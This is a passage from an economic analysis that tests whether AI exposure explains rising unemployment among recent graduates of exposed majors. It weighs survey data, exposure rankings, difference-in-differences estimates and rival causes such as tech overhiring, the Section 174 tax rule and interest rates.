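The average search lengthens from 3.3 months to 4. If the whole class starts searching in June, the average share still looking between June and December rises from about 44% to about 50%. The table by major also includes older graduates, so those 6 points add only about 0.6 points to the published rate. If half the class had jobs waiting when they graduated, the increase would be about 0.3 points. Either increase would be too small to distinguish from sampling error for computer engineering.

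The calculation also assumes that everyone keeps looking for work, which graduates often do not. The Dallas Fed analysis *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, January 2026) examines how young people move in and out of work, using the monthly CPS, which interviews the same people several times. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the employment share of workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% to 15.5%.

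The main change behind the fall was that fewer people went straight from outside the labor force into an exposed job, as students do when they start work right after graduating. Among young people entering the labor force, the rate of finding such a job within the first month had dropped by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023. Layoffs did not explain the fall, because young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to go from a job into unemployment. Unemployed young people also found exposed jobs at rates that moved in line with those of other groups.

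These findings support the idea that employers cut hiring first, but they are not specifically about graduates. Many people aged 20 to 24 do not have degrees, and the most common jobs in the exposed group are retail supervisor, secretary and customer service representative. Atkinson and Yamco also caution that something correlated with AI exposure, such as education, could be the cause.

Measuring unemployment by major has one advantage over measuring it by occupation. The Current Population Survey (CPS) lists unemployed people under their most recent occupation, so a computer science graduate who has never worked as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer, but does count as an unemployed computer science graduate in the table by major.

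### Where the missing hires go

Employers can hire fewer young people without youth unemployment rising. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, estimate that people aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to start a job in an occupation highly exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though the estimate is barely statistically significant. Unemployment among young workers in those occupations stayed flat. Young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or returned to study.

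The two researchers still treat unemployment as their main measure of harm because they expect most harmful displacement to involve a period of searching for work. This reasoning is more convincing for experienced workers who lose a job than for new graduates, who may find it easier to stay in education or take temporary work.

The same cut in graduate jobs can raise the unemployment rate by very different amounts, depending on what the people who miss out do next. In a hypothetical group of 100 graduates, 90 are working, five are looking for work and five are doing neither, so the unemployment rate is 5.3%. Employers then offer ten fewer graduate jobs. If all ten people who miss out keep searching, the rate rises to 15.8%. If four take jobs that don't need a degree, two return to study, one stops looking and three keep searching, it rises to 8.7%.

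A flat unemployment rate is therefore weak evidence that AI has had no effect on graduates. Displacement could leave several traces in graduate statistics, and most of them would not appear in unemployment by major:

| What happens to graduates | Does unemployment by major rise? | Where else it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| They search for longer | Yes, but the published rise is small and more than a year late | Surveys of each graduating class |
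| They lose a job and look for another | Yes, with the same delay | Payroll records and unemployment insurance claims |
| They take a job that needs no degree | No | Underemployment by major |
| They take a graduate job in another field, or a worse-paid one in their own | No | Occupation and earnings by major |
| They return to study | No, because the table excludes students | Graduate school enrollment |
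| They stop looking | No | Employment-to-population ratio by major |
| They stay in a job they already had | No | Rates of starting new jobs |

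## Whether graduates of AI-exposed majors fare worse

The third premise is that AI harms new graduates in proportion to their major's exposure. To test it, researchers must score majors by exposure and check whether graduates of high-scoring majors have started to fare worse. They disagree about how to do each.

### From tasks to majors

The scoring starts with the Labor Department's O*NET database, which lists the tasks that make up each occupation, about 18,000 tasks in all. The most widely used scores come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who considered whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. In the most common version, GPT-4 assigned the scores.

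An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. In Frank and colleagues' published list, dishwashers score 0 and mathematicians score 1. Among broad groups, computer and mathematical occupations have the highest average, 0.74, and construction and extraction occupations have the lowest, 0.07.

A major's exposure is then the average for the occupations its graduates enter, weighted by how many of them work in each:

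- Occupation's exposure = sum of its task scores ÷ number of tasks
- Major's exposure = sum, over all occupations, of (share of the major's graduates in the occupation × the occupation's exposure)

Suppose an invented major leads to three occupations, each with ten tasks:

| Occupation | Tasks scoring 1 | Tasks scoring 0.5 | Tasks scoring 0 | Occupation's exposure | Share of graduates | Contribution |
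|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.40 |
| Office administrator | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 30% | 0.18 |
| Waiter | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.02 |

The major's exposure is 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.60. Employers could use the time AI saves to hire fewer people or to get more work out of the same number, so an exposure of 0.60 does not mean that AI will eliminate 60% of these graduates' jobs.

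The shares of graduates in each occupation should be measured before AI could have changed them. If AI pushed a fifth of the programmers into waiting tables, the shares would become 40%, 30% and 30%, and the major's exposure would fall to 0.53, so the harm to its graduates would make the major look safer.

### Rankings that disagree

Goldman Sachs published an index of more than 180 majors in June 2026. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that management and quantitative methods, computer science, and statistics and decision sciences have the highest risk, while pharmacy, nursing and education are among the safest. *20 College Majors Most Exposed To AI Job Disruption* (Durden, 2026) quotes the bank's note on its method. The index uses the same weighted average as the invented example, but its occupation scores estimate how likely AI is to displace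 workers, not how many tasks it could speed up. The shares come from graduates aged 21 to 30 who held full-time jobs in 2022 to 2024, so any early displacement could already have distorted them.

The Federal Reserve's *Educational Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) avoids that problem by using jobs that graduates held between 2013 and 2021. Its occupation scores come from a survey in which online freelancers judged how closely language modeling and image generation relate to 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension. An occupation scores highly if it relies on the abilities they judged to be closely related. But the job data cover graduates of all ages, and 30% of the political science graduates work in management occupations, which few people enter straight from college.

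Eckhardt and Goldschlag of EIG create a third version by combining the Eloundou scores with the jobs that graduates aged 22 to 27 held before the pandemic.

| Version | What the occupation score estimates | Whose jobs | Years | Fields | Exposure of engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Risk that AI displaces workers | Full-time workers aged 21–30 | 2022–2024 | More than 180 | Relatively low |
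| Federal Reserve | How closely AI relates to the abilities used | Graduates of all ages | 2013–2021 | 136 | About average for language, highest for images |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Share of tasks AI could speed up | Workers aged 22–27 | 2009–2019 | 39 | High |

All three rate computing as highly exposed, but their ratings of engineering differ, which affects computer engineering because the Census Bureau counts it as engineering. The Federal Reserve note also scores individual majors. Computer and systems engineering is the most exposed to image generation, just ahead of civil engineering, and computer science is fourth. Astronomy is the most exposed to language modeling, and computer science is not among the top ten.

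The rankings also differ on teaching. Three of the five majors most exposed to language modeling in the Federal Reserve note train teachers or school counselors, while Goldman puts education among the safest fields. Both could be right, because a language model can draft a lesson but a school still needs an adult in the classroom. The third premise needs a ranking by displacement risk, not exposure. Making one requires a judgment about how employers will use AI, which is part of what the argument is supposed to prove.

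### The loose link between majors and jobs

Even perfect occupation scores would describe many majors badly, because their graduates work in many different occupations. The Census Bureau's *STEM Majors Earned More Than Other STEM Workers* (2021) found that only 28% of employed graduates with science or engineering degrees worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics in 2019.

The people in an exposed occupation also come from many majors. Three in ten graduates in computer and mathematical occupations had studied computing. These occupations also employed about 790,000 graduates with engineering degrees and 690,000 with business degrees in 2024, according to Data USA's *Computer & mathematical occupations*. If AI reduced demand for all these workers equally, about seven in ten of the graduates affected would have degrees in fields other than computing.

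If AI eliminated 10% of the jobs in one occupation, a major with 70% of its graduates in that occupation would lose 7% of its jobs, and a major with 10% there would lose 1%. Given the margins of error in the unemployment table, only the first loss has much chance of being detected.

Unemployment by major is most sensitive to automation in occupations that draw heavily on a single major's graduates. Computing is one example, since most computing graduates work in computing jobs. Office administration is also highly exposed, but few majors lead mainly to it, so AI could eliminate many of its jobs without moving any major far up the unemployment ranking.

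### High unemployment in majors with low exposure

A major can have high unemployment for reasons that long predate AI. The degree may not lead to a particular occupation, so graduates take longer to find a job. There may be more graduates than openings, or graduates may be willing to wait for the kind of work they want. Anthropology can therefore have the highest unemployment rate in the table without AI having harmed its graduates, and unemployment can stay low in an exposed major even as its graduates' prospects get worse.

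A major's published unemployment rate is roughly the sum of four parts: its usual level, the change that affects all graduates that year, any effect of AI, and sampling error. A ranking of majors by this rate mixes all four. Comparing a major's rate with its own past removes the usual level. Comparing its change with that of a less exposed major, a method called difference-in-differences, also removes the change shared by all graduates.

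| Invented majors | 2022 unemployment | 2024 unemployment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure | 3% | 6% | +3 points |
| Low exposure | 7% | 8% | +1 point |

The less exposed major has the higher unemployment rate in both years, but the exposed major's rate rose by 3 points while the other's rose by 1, a difference of 2 points. This difference estimates AI's effect only if the two rates would have changed by the same amount without AI, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without AI, so they usually check whether the groups' rates moved together in earlier years.

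### The Economist's comparison

In May 2026 *The Economist* applied this method to university surveys, collected by NACE, that ask new graduates whether they are working, looking for work or studying. Between the classes of 2022 and 2024, full-time employment fell by 6.6 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of fields and by 1.5 points in the least exposed fifth. The difference-in-differences is −5.1 points.

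Daily Nous' *Philosophy Majors’ Job Prospects and the Spread of AI Technology* (2026) gives some of the results by field. Employment fell by 7% to 14% in fields such as computer science, information sciences, communications and electrical engineering. It rose by about 4% in philosophy, which *The Economist* rated as having little exposure to AI. The analysis also used more limited data from 13 universities to include the class of 2025. At those universities, full-time employment in the most exposed fields had been stable, then fell from nearly 70% to 55% in three years.

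These surveys suit the question better than the unemployment table. They follow each class for about six months after graduation, so older graduates don't dilute the result. They also measure full-time employment, which falls when graduates settle for part-time work or stop looking. The result is the strongest direct support for the third premise, but it depends on the starting year, who responded, how many graduates went on to further study, and which majors are in the exposed group.

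### The starting year

NACE's *Outcomes Rate for Class of 2022 Bachelor’s Grads Returned to Pre-Pandemic Levels* describes the labor market that the class of 2022 entered as exceptionally strong. Across all fields, 59.1% of that class had full-time jobs within six months, up from 55.3% of the class of 2021. The share then fell to just over 57% for 2023 and just under 55% for 2024, according to NACE's *Outcomes Rates Nudge Up for Class of 2024 Bachelor’s, Master’s Graduates*. That left the 2024 share more than 4 points below the 2022 level but only slightly below the 2021 level.

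A boom that lifts all fields equally does not bias the comparison. But if the boom was larger in exposed fields, its end would look like damage from AI, as in these invented figures:

| Full-time employment | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed fields | 65% | 70% | 63.4% |
| Less exposed fields | 55% | 56.5% | 55% |

Starting from 2022, the difference-in-differences is −5.1 points, the same as *The Economist* found. Starting from 2021, it is only −1.6 points.

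The evidence for a short boom is mixed. EIG found that computing graduates' employment in 2023 was lower than in 2022 but about the same as in 2021, which fits a boom. However, *The Economist* found that employment in the most exposed fields was stable before 2022. The end of a boom also probably doesn't explain the whole fall to 55% at the 13 universities, since full-time employment would have had to rise by about 15 points beforehand.

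### Who answered

The NACE data are not a random sample. NACE's *First Destinations for the Class of 2024* covers universities that awarded 28.9% of that year's bachelor's degrees, and the participating universities change from year to year. The universities also lose track of some graduates, and NACE calls the share of a class whose outcomes are known the knowledge rate. If graduates with good jobs are more likely to reply, a falling knowledge rate can distort the trend.

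James Madison University in Virginia publishes enough detail to show how much this could matter. The figures for its computer science graduates come from JMU's *First Destination Career Outcomes Report Class of 2022* (2023) and its editions for the class of 2024 (2025) and the class of 2025 (2026). The last column gives the range for the whole class, from the result if none of the missing graduates were working to the result if all of them were.

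| Class | Graduates | Knowledge rate | Working | Still looking | Possible share of whole class working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 104 | 88.5% | 88.0% | 3.3% | 78–89% |
| 2024 | 128 | 75.8% | 74.2% | 18.6% | 56–80% |
| 2025 | 157 | 79.6% | 78.4% | 8.0% | 62–83% |

The ranges for 2022 and 2024 overlap slightly, so missing answers could explain the whole fall, but only if almost every missing graduate was working in 2024 and almost none were in 2022, which is unlikely.

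Among the university's engineering graduates, the knowledge rate fell even further, from 86.6% to 70.0%, but the share working fell only from 88.0% to 85.8%. The difference-in-differences between computer science and engineering is −13.8 − (−2.2) = −11.6 points, and it narrows to −7.3 points if the class of 2025 replaces the class of 2024. Computer science graduates in particular therefore fared worse. Whether this supports the third premise depends on which exposure ranking is right about engineering, because Eckhardt and Goldschlag put both fields in their highly exposed group.

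The partial recovery in 2025 also shows why the choice of 13 universities matters. The University of Maryland's *UMD Computer Science Graduates Report 95% Job Placement Rate* describes a similar improvement, to 95% from the 93% the university gave for the class of 2024. Placement rates are not comparable with full-time employment rates, but neither university's results point to a continuing collapse. NACE scheduled its national results for the class of 2025 for fall 2026, and these should provide a much broader check.

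### Graduates who went on to study

A graduating class's full-time employment rate falls when more of its members go to graduate school, even if none of them are unemployed. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Manning CICS's *Destination Report* for the class of 2023 lists 52% of computing graduates as working and 21% as continuing their education. For the class of 2025, Manning CICS reports 41% and 32%, respectively. The share working fell by 11 points, and the share continuing their education rose by the same amount.

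An analysis of full-time employment would count this change as a large loss, but it would not appear in the unemployment table. It may be a loss if students chose a master's degree because they could not find a job. They may also have wanted to specialize in AI, and the two shares alone cannot distinguish these motives.

### The weight of computing

Computing graduates could account for most of the gap, even though the premise is about AI exposure in general. Suppose they make up 40% of the most exposed fifth and their full-time employment fell by 12 points, while it fell by 3 points in the other exposed fields. The average fall would be 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.6 points, which is what *The Economist* found. Employment fell by 1.5 points in the least exposed fields, so excluding computing would shrink the gap from 5.1 points to 1.5.

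In that case, the comparison would mainly show that computing graduates had a few bad years, which was already well known. The decline in communications is evidence against this, because few communications graduates become programmers. Repeating the analysis without computing and electrical engineering would be a better test, and *The Economist* already had the data needed for it.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag find that graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees earn the highest wages, so a slump in well-paid graduate jobs would look like an effect of AI exposure. Using online career profiles, Frank and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release the class of 2022 was under-represented in all but the lowest-paid 30% of first jobs. This shortfall followed pay more consistently than it followed AI exposure. Both the shortfall in exposed jobs and the rise in unemployment claims in exposed occupations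 began before ChatGPT's release.

### Exposure measured from coursework

Frank and colleagues also measured AI exposure by what students learn instead of where they work. Using 3 million course syllabi, they calculated how closely each course's learning objectives resemble each task in O*NET. They multiplied each similarity by the task's AI exposure, added up the results, and averaged these scores for each graduate's field and university. The sample contains 1,258,068 people who graduated between 2019 and 2024 and found a first job.

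After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more exposed coursework had slightly shorter job searches, by about 4.6 days per standard deviation of exposure compared with the period before. The result had the same direction in all 50 random subsamples of 50,000 graduates. The corresponding gain in pay was only 0.2% and did not appear reliably in the subsamples. Together, the coursework terms explain almost none of the variation in search length or pay.

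Job exposure had the opposite association. Before ChatGPT, graduates who entered occupations one standard deviation more exposed spent 2.7 fewer days searching for work, and afterwards they spent 3.4 more days. Their pay advantage shrank from 4.4% to 1.3%. The same data therefore show a small benefit from exposed coursework and a small penalty in exposed jobs.

This does not refute the third premise, which concerns differences between fields, such as computing and philosophy. The analysis controls for field of study and university, which removes those differences. In effect, it tests whether a computing program does better when its courses are more exposed than its field and university would predict.

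The measure also ranks fields strangely. Computing comes 21st of 38, almost exactly at the average for all courses. Construction trades, culinary services and mechanical repair score higher, even though construction jobs are the least exposed group in the Eloundou scores. Community colleges score high, and Princeton scores lowest. Frank and colleagues explain that courses score higher when their objectives resemble workplace tasks. The shorter job searches may therefore reflect the value of practical courses in a weak market, whether or not AI can do the tasks they teach.

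Students also choose their courses and universities. More career-minded students may pick practical programs and search harder for work, and the study cannot separate the effect of these differences from the effect of the coursework. The newest syllabi date from 2017, so the scores for the class of 2024 are based on courses taught before most of those students started college. For half of the programs, the score is based on six or fewer syllabi.

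### Whether exposed graduates left their field

If AI were making exposed occupations harder to enter, some graduates should be taking jobs in other ones. Eckhardt and Goldschlag looked for this in ACS data. They found the three most common occupation groups for each degree in 2015 to 2019, then calculated what share of later graduates worked in them. The share changed little, both for the most exposed degrees and for all degrees together. Among computing graduates, the share in computer and mathematical jobs was less than one percentage point lower in 2023 and 2024 than before the pandemic.

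This is good evidence that young computing graduates had not moved into other kinds of work in large numbers by 2024. It is weaker evidence about new graduates, because the sample includes people up to 27, many of whom started their jobs before ChatGPT. The occupation groups are also broad, so a graduate who hoped to be a software developer but took a help desk job would stay in the same group. If employers hired fewer computing graduates as programmers and the rest kept looking, the occupations of those with jobs would not change. Eckhardt and Goldschlag suggest that graduates may be holding out for work in their field.

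*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) sets out a design that addresses several of these problems. The researchers score each major by the jobs its graduates held before language models spread, then track later graduates through Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes, a Census Bureau program that links university records to earnings records. This lets them compare employment, earnings, time to first job and job changes at fixed points after graduation without surveying graduates. They also separate majors that lead to a narrow set of exposed occupations from those whose graduates have less exposed alternatives, because the narrow majors should fare worse if displacement is the cause.

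The effect on graduates' unemployment looks small when AI exposure is measured by occupation. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) estimate that unemployment rose by 0.55 percentage points among graduates in more exposed occupations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.9 points. They found no rise in placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. A stricter version of the analysis gives 0.42 points, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

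The increase was about the same in every age group, which supports a link between exposure and unemployment but not the idea that AI affects young graduates first. But these estimates come from the CPS, so they leave out graduates who have never had a job.

### Exposed occupations in Britain

Britain has a different technology sector, so its data provide a separate check. *The graduate jobs market isn't collapsing* (Ball, 2026) analyzes the official survey that asked people who left university in 2023/24 about their work 15 months later. The number of new graduates working in coding and management consulting fell, as the exposure scores would predict. But accountants and lawyers saw among the largest increases, even though the Federal Reserve note ranks accounting as the sixth most exposed major to language modeling. Teaching and housing also saw large falls, and education and government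 cut graduate recruitment more than any other industries. Ball concludes that weak public-sector hiring explains the decline better than AI does.

Ball's breakdown is by occupation, so it tests the occupational scores used to calculate a major's exposure, not the majors themselves. If lawyers and programmers have similarly high exposure but opposite outcomes, a major's average score will be a poor guide to how its graduates fare. In *AI and young graduates*, Allas finds similar unevenness in British job advertisements, with steep falls in exposed junior roles in law, media and marketing, while demand for finance and information technology professionals held up better.

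### The same test on the unemployment table

Applying difference-in-differences to individual majors in the New York Fed's table gives contradictory results depending on which majors are compared. Between 2023 and 2024, unemployment rose by 0.9 points in computer science and by 1.9 points in philosophy, so the exposed major did better by 1 point. Over the same period, unemployment rose by 0.3 points in computer engineering and fell by 1.5 points in anthropology, so the exposed major did worse by 1.8 points.

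Sampling error is one reason AI's effect is hard to isolate. A difference-in-differences combines four estimates, and if each has a standard error of 1.8 points, as for computer engineering in 2023, the result has a standard error of 1.8 × √4 = 3.6 points. The estimated effect would have to reach about 7 points to be statistically significant.

Grouping majors by exposure would make differences in unemployment easier to detect. Detecting a difference-in-differences of 1 percentage point when unemployment is around 4.5% requires an effective sample of about 6,600 per group in each year. At a sampling rate of 1%, each group must contain at least 660,000 recent graduates. NACE's coverage figures imply that American universities award nearly 2 million bachelor's degrees a year, so a group with a fifth of the graduates from six classes would have more than 2 million people, before subtracting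 students and others outside the labor force.

The ACS is therefore probably large enough to show whether exposed majors as a group are falling behind other majors. It is too small to show this for most individual majors, and a forecaster would need those results to tell which profession might be affected next.

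## Technology hiring, interest rates and tax rules

The fourth premise is that nothing except AI explains high unemployment in exposed majors. Computing graduates are the most important case, and in 2022 three other things happened to the firms that usually hire them. A pandemic hiring surge ended, a change in tax law made developers more expensive, and interest rates rose sharply. All three began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Each should have hit somewhat different workers at different times:

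| Cause | Start | Who should suffer most | When it should ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the hiring surge | Early 2022 | Applicants to technology firms | When firms no longer have surplus staff |
| Tax rule | 2022 tax year, with many first bills in April 2023 | Developers at small American firms near break-even | After July 2025 |
| Higher interest rates | March 2022 | Workers in industries that depend on borrowing or distant profits | Some time after rates fall |
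| AI | When firms adopt capable tools | Beginners in exposed jobs, in any industry | Not while AI keeps taking over more work |

### The pandemic hiring surge

Software job postings peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* is an index that equals 100 in February 2020, just before the pandemic. It had fallen to 66.0 by February 7, 2025, and rose to 72.1 by May 1, 2026. In June, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site, put software postings 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Postings for all jobs were near their February 2020 level.

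Overhiring could explain both the boom and the depth of the fall. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* suggests that technology companies needed fewer recruits partly because they had hired so many during the boom. Banking and finance had the second-largest boom, and postings there have also been weak. Laura Ullrich of Indeed, cited by CIO Dive, also attributes some of the weakness in technology hiring to overstaffing.

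Employment figures fit this account. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, employment in the information sector, which includes software publishing, fell by 8.5% between 2023 and 2026 but was only 2.0% lower than in 2019. The sector must therefore have grown by about 7% between 2019 and 2023, and more than three-quarters of the later loss reversed that growth. In a broader group of high-tech industries, which employ about one in ten young graduates, employment has fallen by only 0.7% since 2023. Job postings can fall sharply while employment barely changes, because a firm that stops growing needs far fewer recruits.

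Overstaffed firms hire fewer graduates, much as automating firms do, but only until enough employees have left. Suppose a firm needs 100 programmers but has 120. If 10% leave each year and it hires nobody, it will have 108 after one year and 97 after two, so it must start recruiting again during the second year. If only 5% leave each year, it can wait until the fourth year. Overhiring is therefore a good explanation for weak hiring in 2023 and 2024, but a less convincing one for 2026, unless very few people have been leaving their jobs.

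Overhiring by technology firms also doesn't explain why young people in other exposed jobs are struggling. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that young workers in exposed occupations still fall behind with technology firms and computer occupations excluded. But the exclusion removes most of the jobs that computing graduates take, so overhiring could still be the main reason for their high unemployment.

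### A tax bill on money already spent

Section 174 of the US tax code sets how firms deduct spending on research and development, including software development. Until 2022, firms could deduct this spending in the year they spent the money. A 2017 law required them, starting in 2022, to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and fifteen years for work done abroad. SIEPR's *American innovation got slammed* explains that Congress added the rule to reduce the tax package's cost on paper and expected to repeal it before it took effect. Congress failed to agree on a repeal in 2022, and a second attempt failed in the Senate in 2024.

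Orosz (2024), in *The Pulse #75*, gives the example of a software firm with $1 million of revenue, five developers who earn $200,000 each, and no other costs. Under the old rule, it has no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it can deduct only 10% of the developers' pay in the first year, then 20% in each of the next four years and 10% in the sixth. Its first-year taxable profit is $900,000, and it owes $189,000 at the 21% corporate rate. It has already paid all its revenue to its developers, so it must borrow the money or lay someone off.

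If the firm continues with the same revenue and staff, each year's deduction includes part of the pay from earlier years:

| Year | Developer pay | Deduction | Taxable profit | Tax at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $189,000 |
| 2 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 | $147,000 |
| 3 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $105,000 |
| 4 | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 | $63,000 |
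| 5 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| 6 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

The firm pays $525,000 in tax over five years without ever making a profit. In principle the rule only delays deductions, but the firm can use them later only if it spends less on development while still earning revenue.

Few employers were in this position. Orosz notes that the rule made little difference to start-ups with large losses, which still had no taxable profit, or to Google, which already spread many of its software costs over several years. Microsoft paid an extra $4.8 billion in tax in 2023 but made a profit of $72 billion. The rule was most dangerous for small firms near break-even.

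*The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) provides the best evidence of the rule's effect. It compares listed American companies whose financial year ended in December 2022, which the rule already covered, with those whose year ended between September and November, which it did not yet cover. R&D spending fell by 4.5% on average in the first group relative to the second, and by 11.6% among the most research-intensive companies. Companies with easier access to money largely maintained their research and cut share buybacks and capital investment instead.

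The study measures R&D spending rather than jobs, although the pay of scientists and engineers makes up at least half of that spending. Forecasts of the tax rule's effect on jobs were modest. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, estimated that cancelling the rule would create about 19,500 jobs, and ITIF's *R&D Amortization Rule in 2017 Tax Law Will Cut U.S. Growth* (2021) predicted a loss of 48,000 direct jobs after ten years. Quartz claims that the rule contributed to the loss of hundreds of thousands of white-collar jobs, and notes that technology firms had laid off more than half a million workers since the start of 2023. The larger forecast is less than a tenth of those layoffs. The comparison is rough because layoff counts include people whom other firms soon hired, but it suggests that the rule was a minor cause of the slump.

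The rule also affected companies at different times. Cowx and colleagues found that R&D spending at the affected companies was already falling in the first quarter of 2022. But many small firms learned of the change only when they prepared their 2022 tax returns, and Orosz reports that the first payments were due in April 2023. These firms felt the effect after ChatGPT's release, so a study that attributes every change after November 2022 to AI could wrongly include the effect of their tax bills.

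### After the deduction returned

Congress restored immediate deduction of domestic research costs on July 4, 2025. The change applies to tax years that begin after December 31, 2024, according to Cooley's *The ‘One Big Beautiful Bill Act’ Permits Immediate Deduction* (2025), and firms can also deduct remaining costs from earlier years sooner. Eligible small businesses can apply the old treatment retroactively to 2022, according to the National Science Foundation. If the previous tax rule had been a major obstacle to hiring, hiring should have recovered after its removal.

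Software postings recovered, but slowly at first. On December 5, 2025, five months after the law passed, the index was 67.4 in FRED's series, only slightly higher than in early February. It rose to 71.0 by February 27, 2026 and 72.1 by May 1. Firms often set budgets once a year, so a delay until early 2026 is consistent with a tax effect.

The tax change may have helped the recovery, but something else was probably raising demand too. Indeed Hiring Lab found that software's share of job postings was also rising in most of the other large economies it studied, where the American rule did not apply in the same way. In the United States, postings over the year to May 2026 rose most in AI-exposed occupations generally, including ones that do little research.

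The recovery also did little for new graduates. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in their title accounted for 37%. If developers cost less to employ, firms should be encouraged to hire juniors as well as seniors. The larger increase in senior roles is consistent with AI substituting for beginners, but cautious employers might also prefer experienced people when they resume hiring.

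### Why interest rates matter to young programmers

In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began its steepest interest rate increases in four decades. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce the present value of future profits. At an interest rate of 2%, a profit of $1 million due in ten years is worth $1,000,000 ÷ 1.02^10, or about $820,000, today. At 6% it is worth about $558,000, which is 32% less. The same rise in rates reduces the value of a profit due next year by only 4%. A company that hires programmers to build a product that won't make a profit for years therefore has more reason to cut back than one that earns profits right away.

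Under this explanation, hiring should weaken from 2022 in many industries, including construction, where AI can do little of the work.

### What the unemployment claims show

Frank and colleagues looked for the start of the downturn in unemployment insurance records, which cover every month from January 2015 to October 2025. Each state reports how many people are claiming benefits and which broad occupation they last worked in. The researchers combined these counts with annual employment figures to estimate each occupation's unemployment risk:

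- Unemployment risk = 4 × weekly claimants ÷ (4 × weekly claimants + people employed)

The researchers multiply the weekly count of claimants by four to get a monthly one. With 1,000 weekly claimants and 96,000 people employed, the risk is 4,000 ÷ (4,000 + 96,000), or 4%. Many people claim for several weeks in a row, so this method probably counts them more than once and makes the estimated levels too high. Percentage changes over time should still be reliable.

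Workers in occupations exposed to AI usually have a lower risk of unemployment than less exposed workers, by 20% to 80% depending on the period. This advantage shrank rapidly from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In the most exposed occupations, the risk started rising after a low point in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and leveled off after the release. The pattern is the same under three other measures of AI exposure, two of which use records of how people use Anthropic's Claude.

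The table gives the average risk for six of the 22 occupation groups. The final column compares the latest period with the years before the pandemic.

| Occupation group | AI exposure | 2015–19 | 2022 | 2023–25 | Change from 2022 | Change from 2015–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.74 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% | +87% | +19% |
| Office and administrative | 0.60 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% | +22% | −3% |
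| Business and financial | 0.52 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 2.7% | +39% | −15% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.49 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +47% | −14% |
| Production | 0.13 | 6.9% | 4.2% | 5.3% | +27% | −22% |
| Construction | 0.07 | 11.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% | +5% | −25% |

Unemployment risk was unusually low in 2022, so the later increases look dramatic. Of these six groups, only computing has a higher risk than in 2015–19. Risk has fallen in the other exposed groups, but by less than in production and construction, so their position relative to less exposed workers has still worsened.

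Risk also rose unusually sharply in computing compared with other exposed work. Office and administrative occupations are the second most exposed group, yet their risk rose by only 22% from 2022, less than in production. If AI exposure alone determined the increase, risk should have risen more for office workers than for engineers. A slump in technology hiring better explains the large rise in computing.

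GitHub's Copilot, an earlier AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types, is unlikely to explain the rise. It became publicly available in June 2022, after risk had begun to rise, and it was of no use to most office workers or lawyers, whose risk rose at about the same time.

### How precisely the records date the turn

Frank and colleagues also used a statistical method that searches for lasting changes in the average level of risk, without giving it ChatGPT's release date. It found changes in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022 in all five exposure groups, and another between April and June 2023 in the three most exposed groups. They note that risk flattened or fell after this last change.

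These dates are less informative than they look because the method required at least twelve months between changes. Once it had identified a change in April 2022, it could not identify another in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The April 2022 change also appears in the least exposed occupations, which suggests a general shift in the labor market.

The records are also weakest where technology employment is concentrated. California reported no claimants from computer occupations in 48 of the 70 months between January 2020 and October 2025, almost certainly because of a reporting problem. The researchers leave out the missing months, and their national average gives every state the same weight. California and Washington, where many large technology companies are based, are among the few states where risk in computing rose after ChatGPT's release. The national average could understate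 a later rise in these states.

Finally, unemployment claims mostly record job losses. Many new graduates have not worked long enough to qualify for benefits, so the cut in hiring assumed in the second premise might not show up in claims.

### Interest rates or ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues then estimated how the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations varies with the Federal Reserve's policy rate. In their model, the ratio of the risk in a fully exposed occupation to the risk in an unexposed one is:

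- Ratio = 10^(−0.467 + 0.075 × interest rate in percent)

The exposed occupation's risk is 66% lower at an interest rate of zero (a ratio of 0.34) but only 19% lower at 5% (a ratio of 0.81). Higher interest rates can therefore statistically account for most of the exposed workers' lost advantage.

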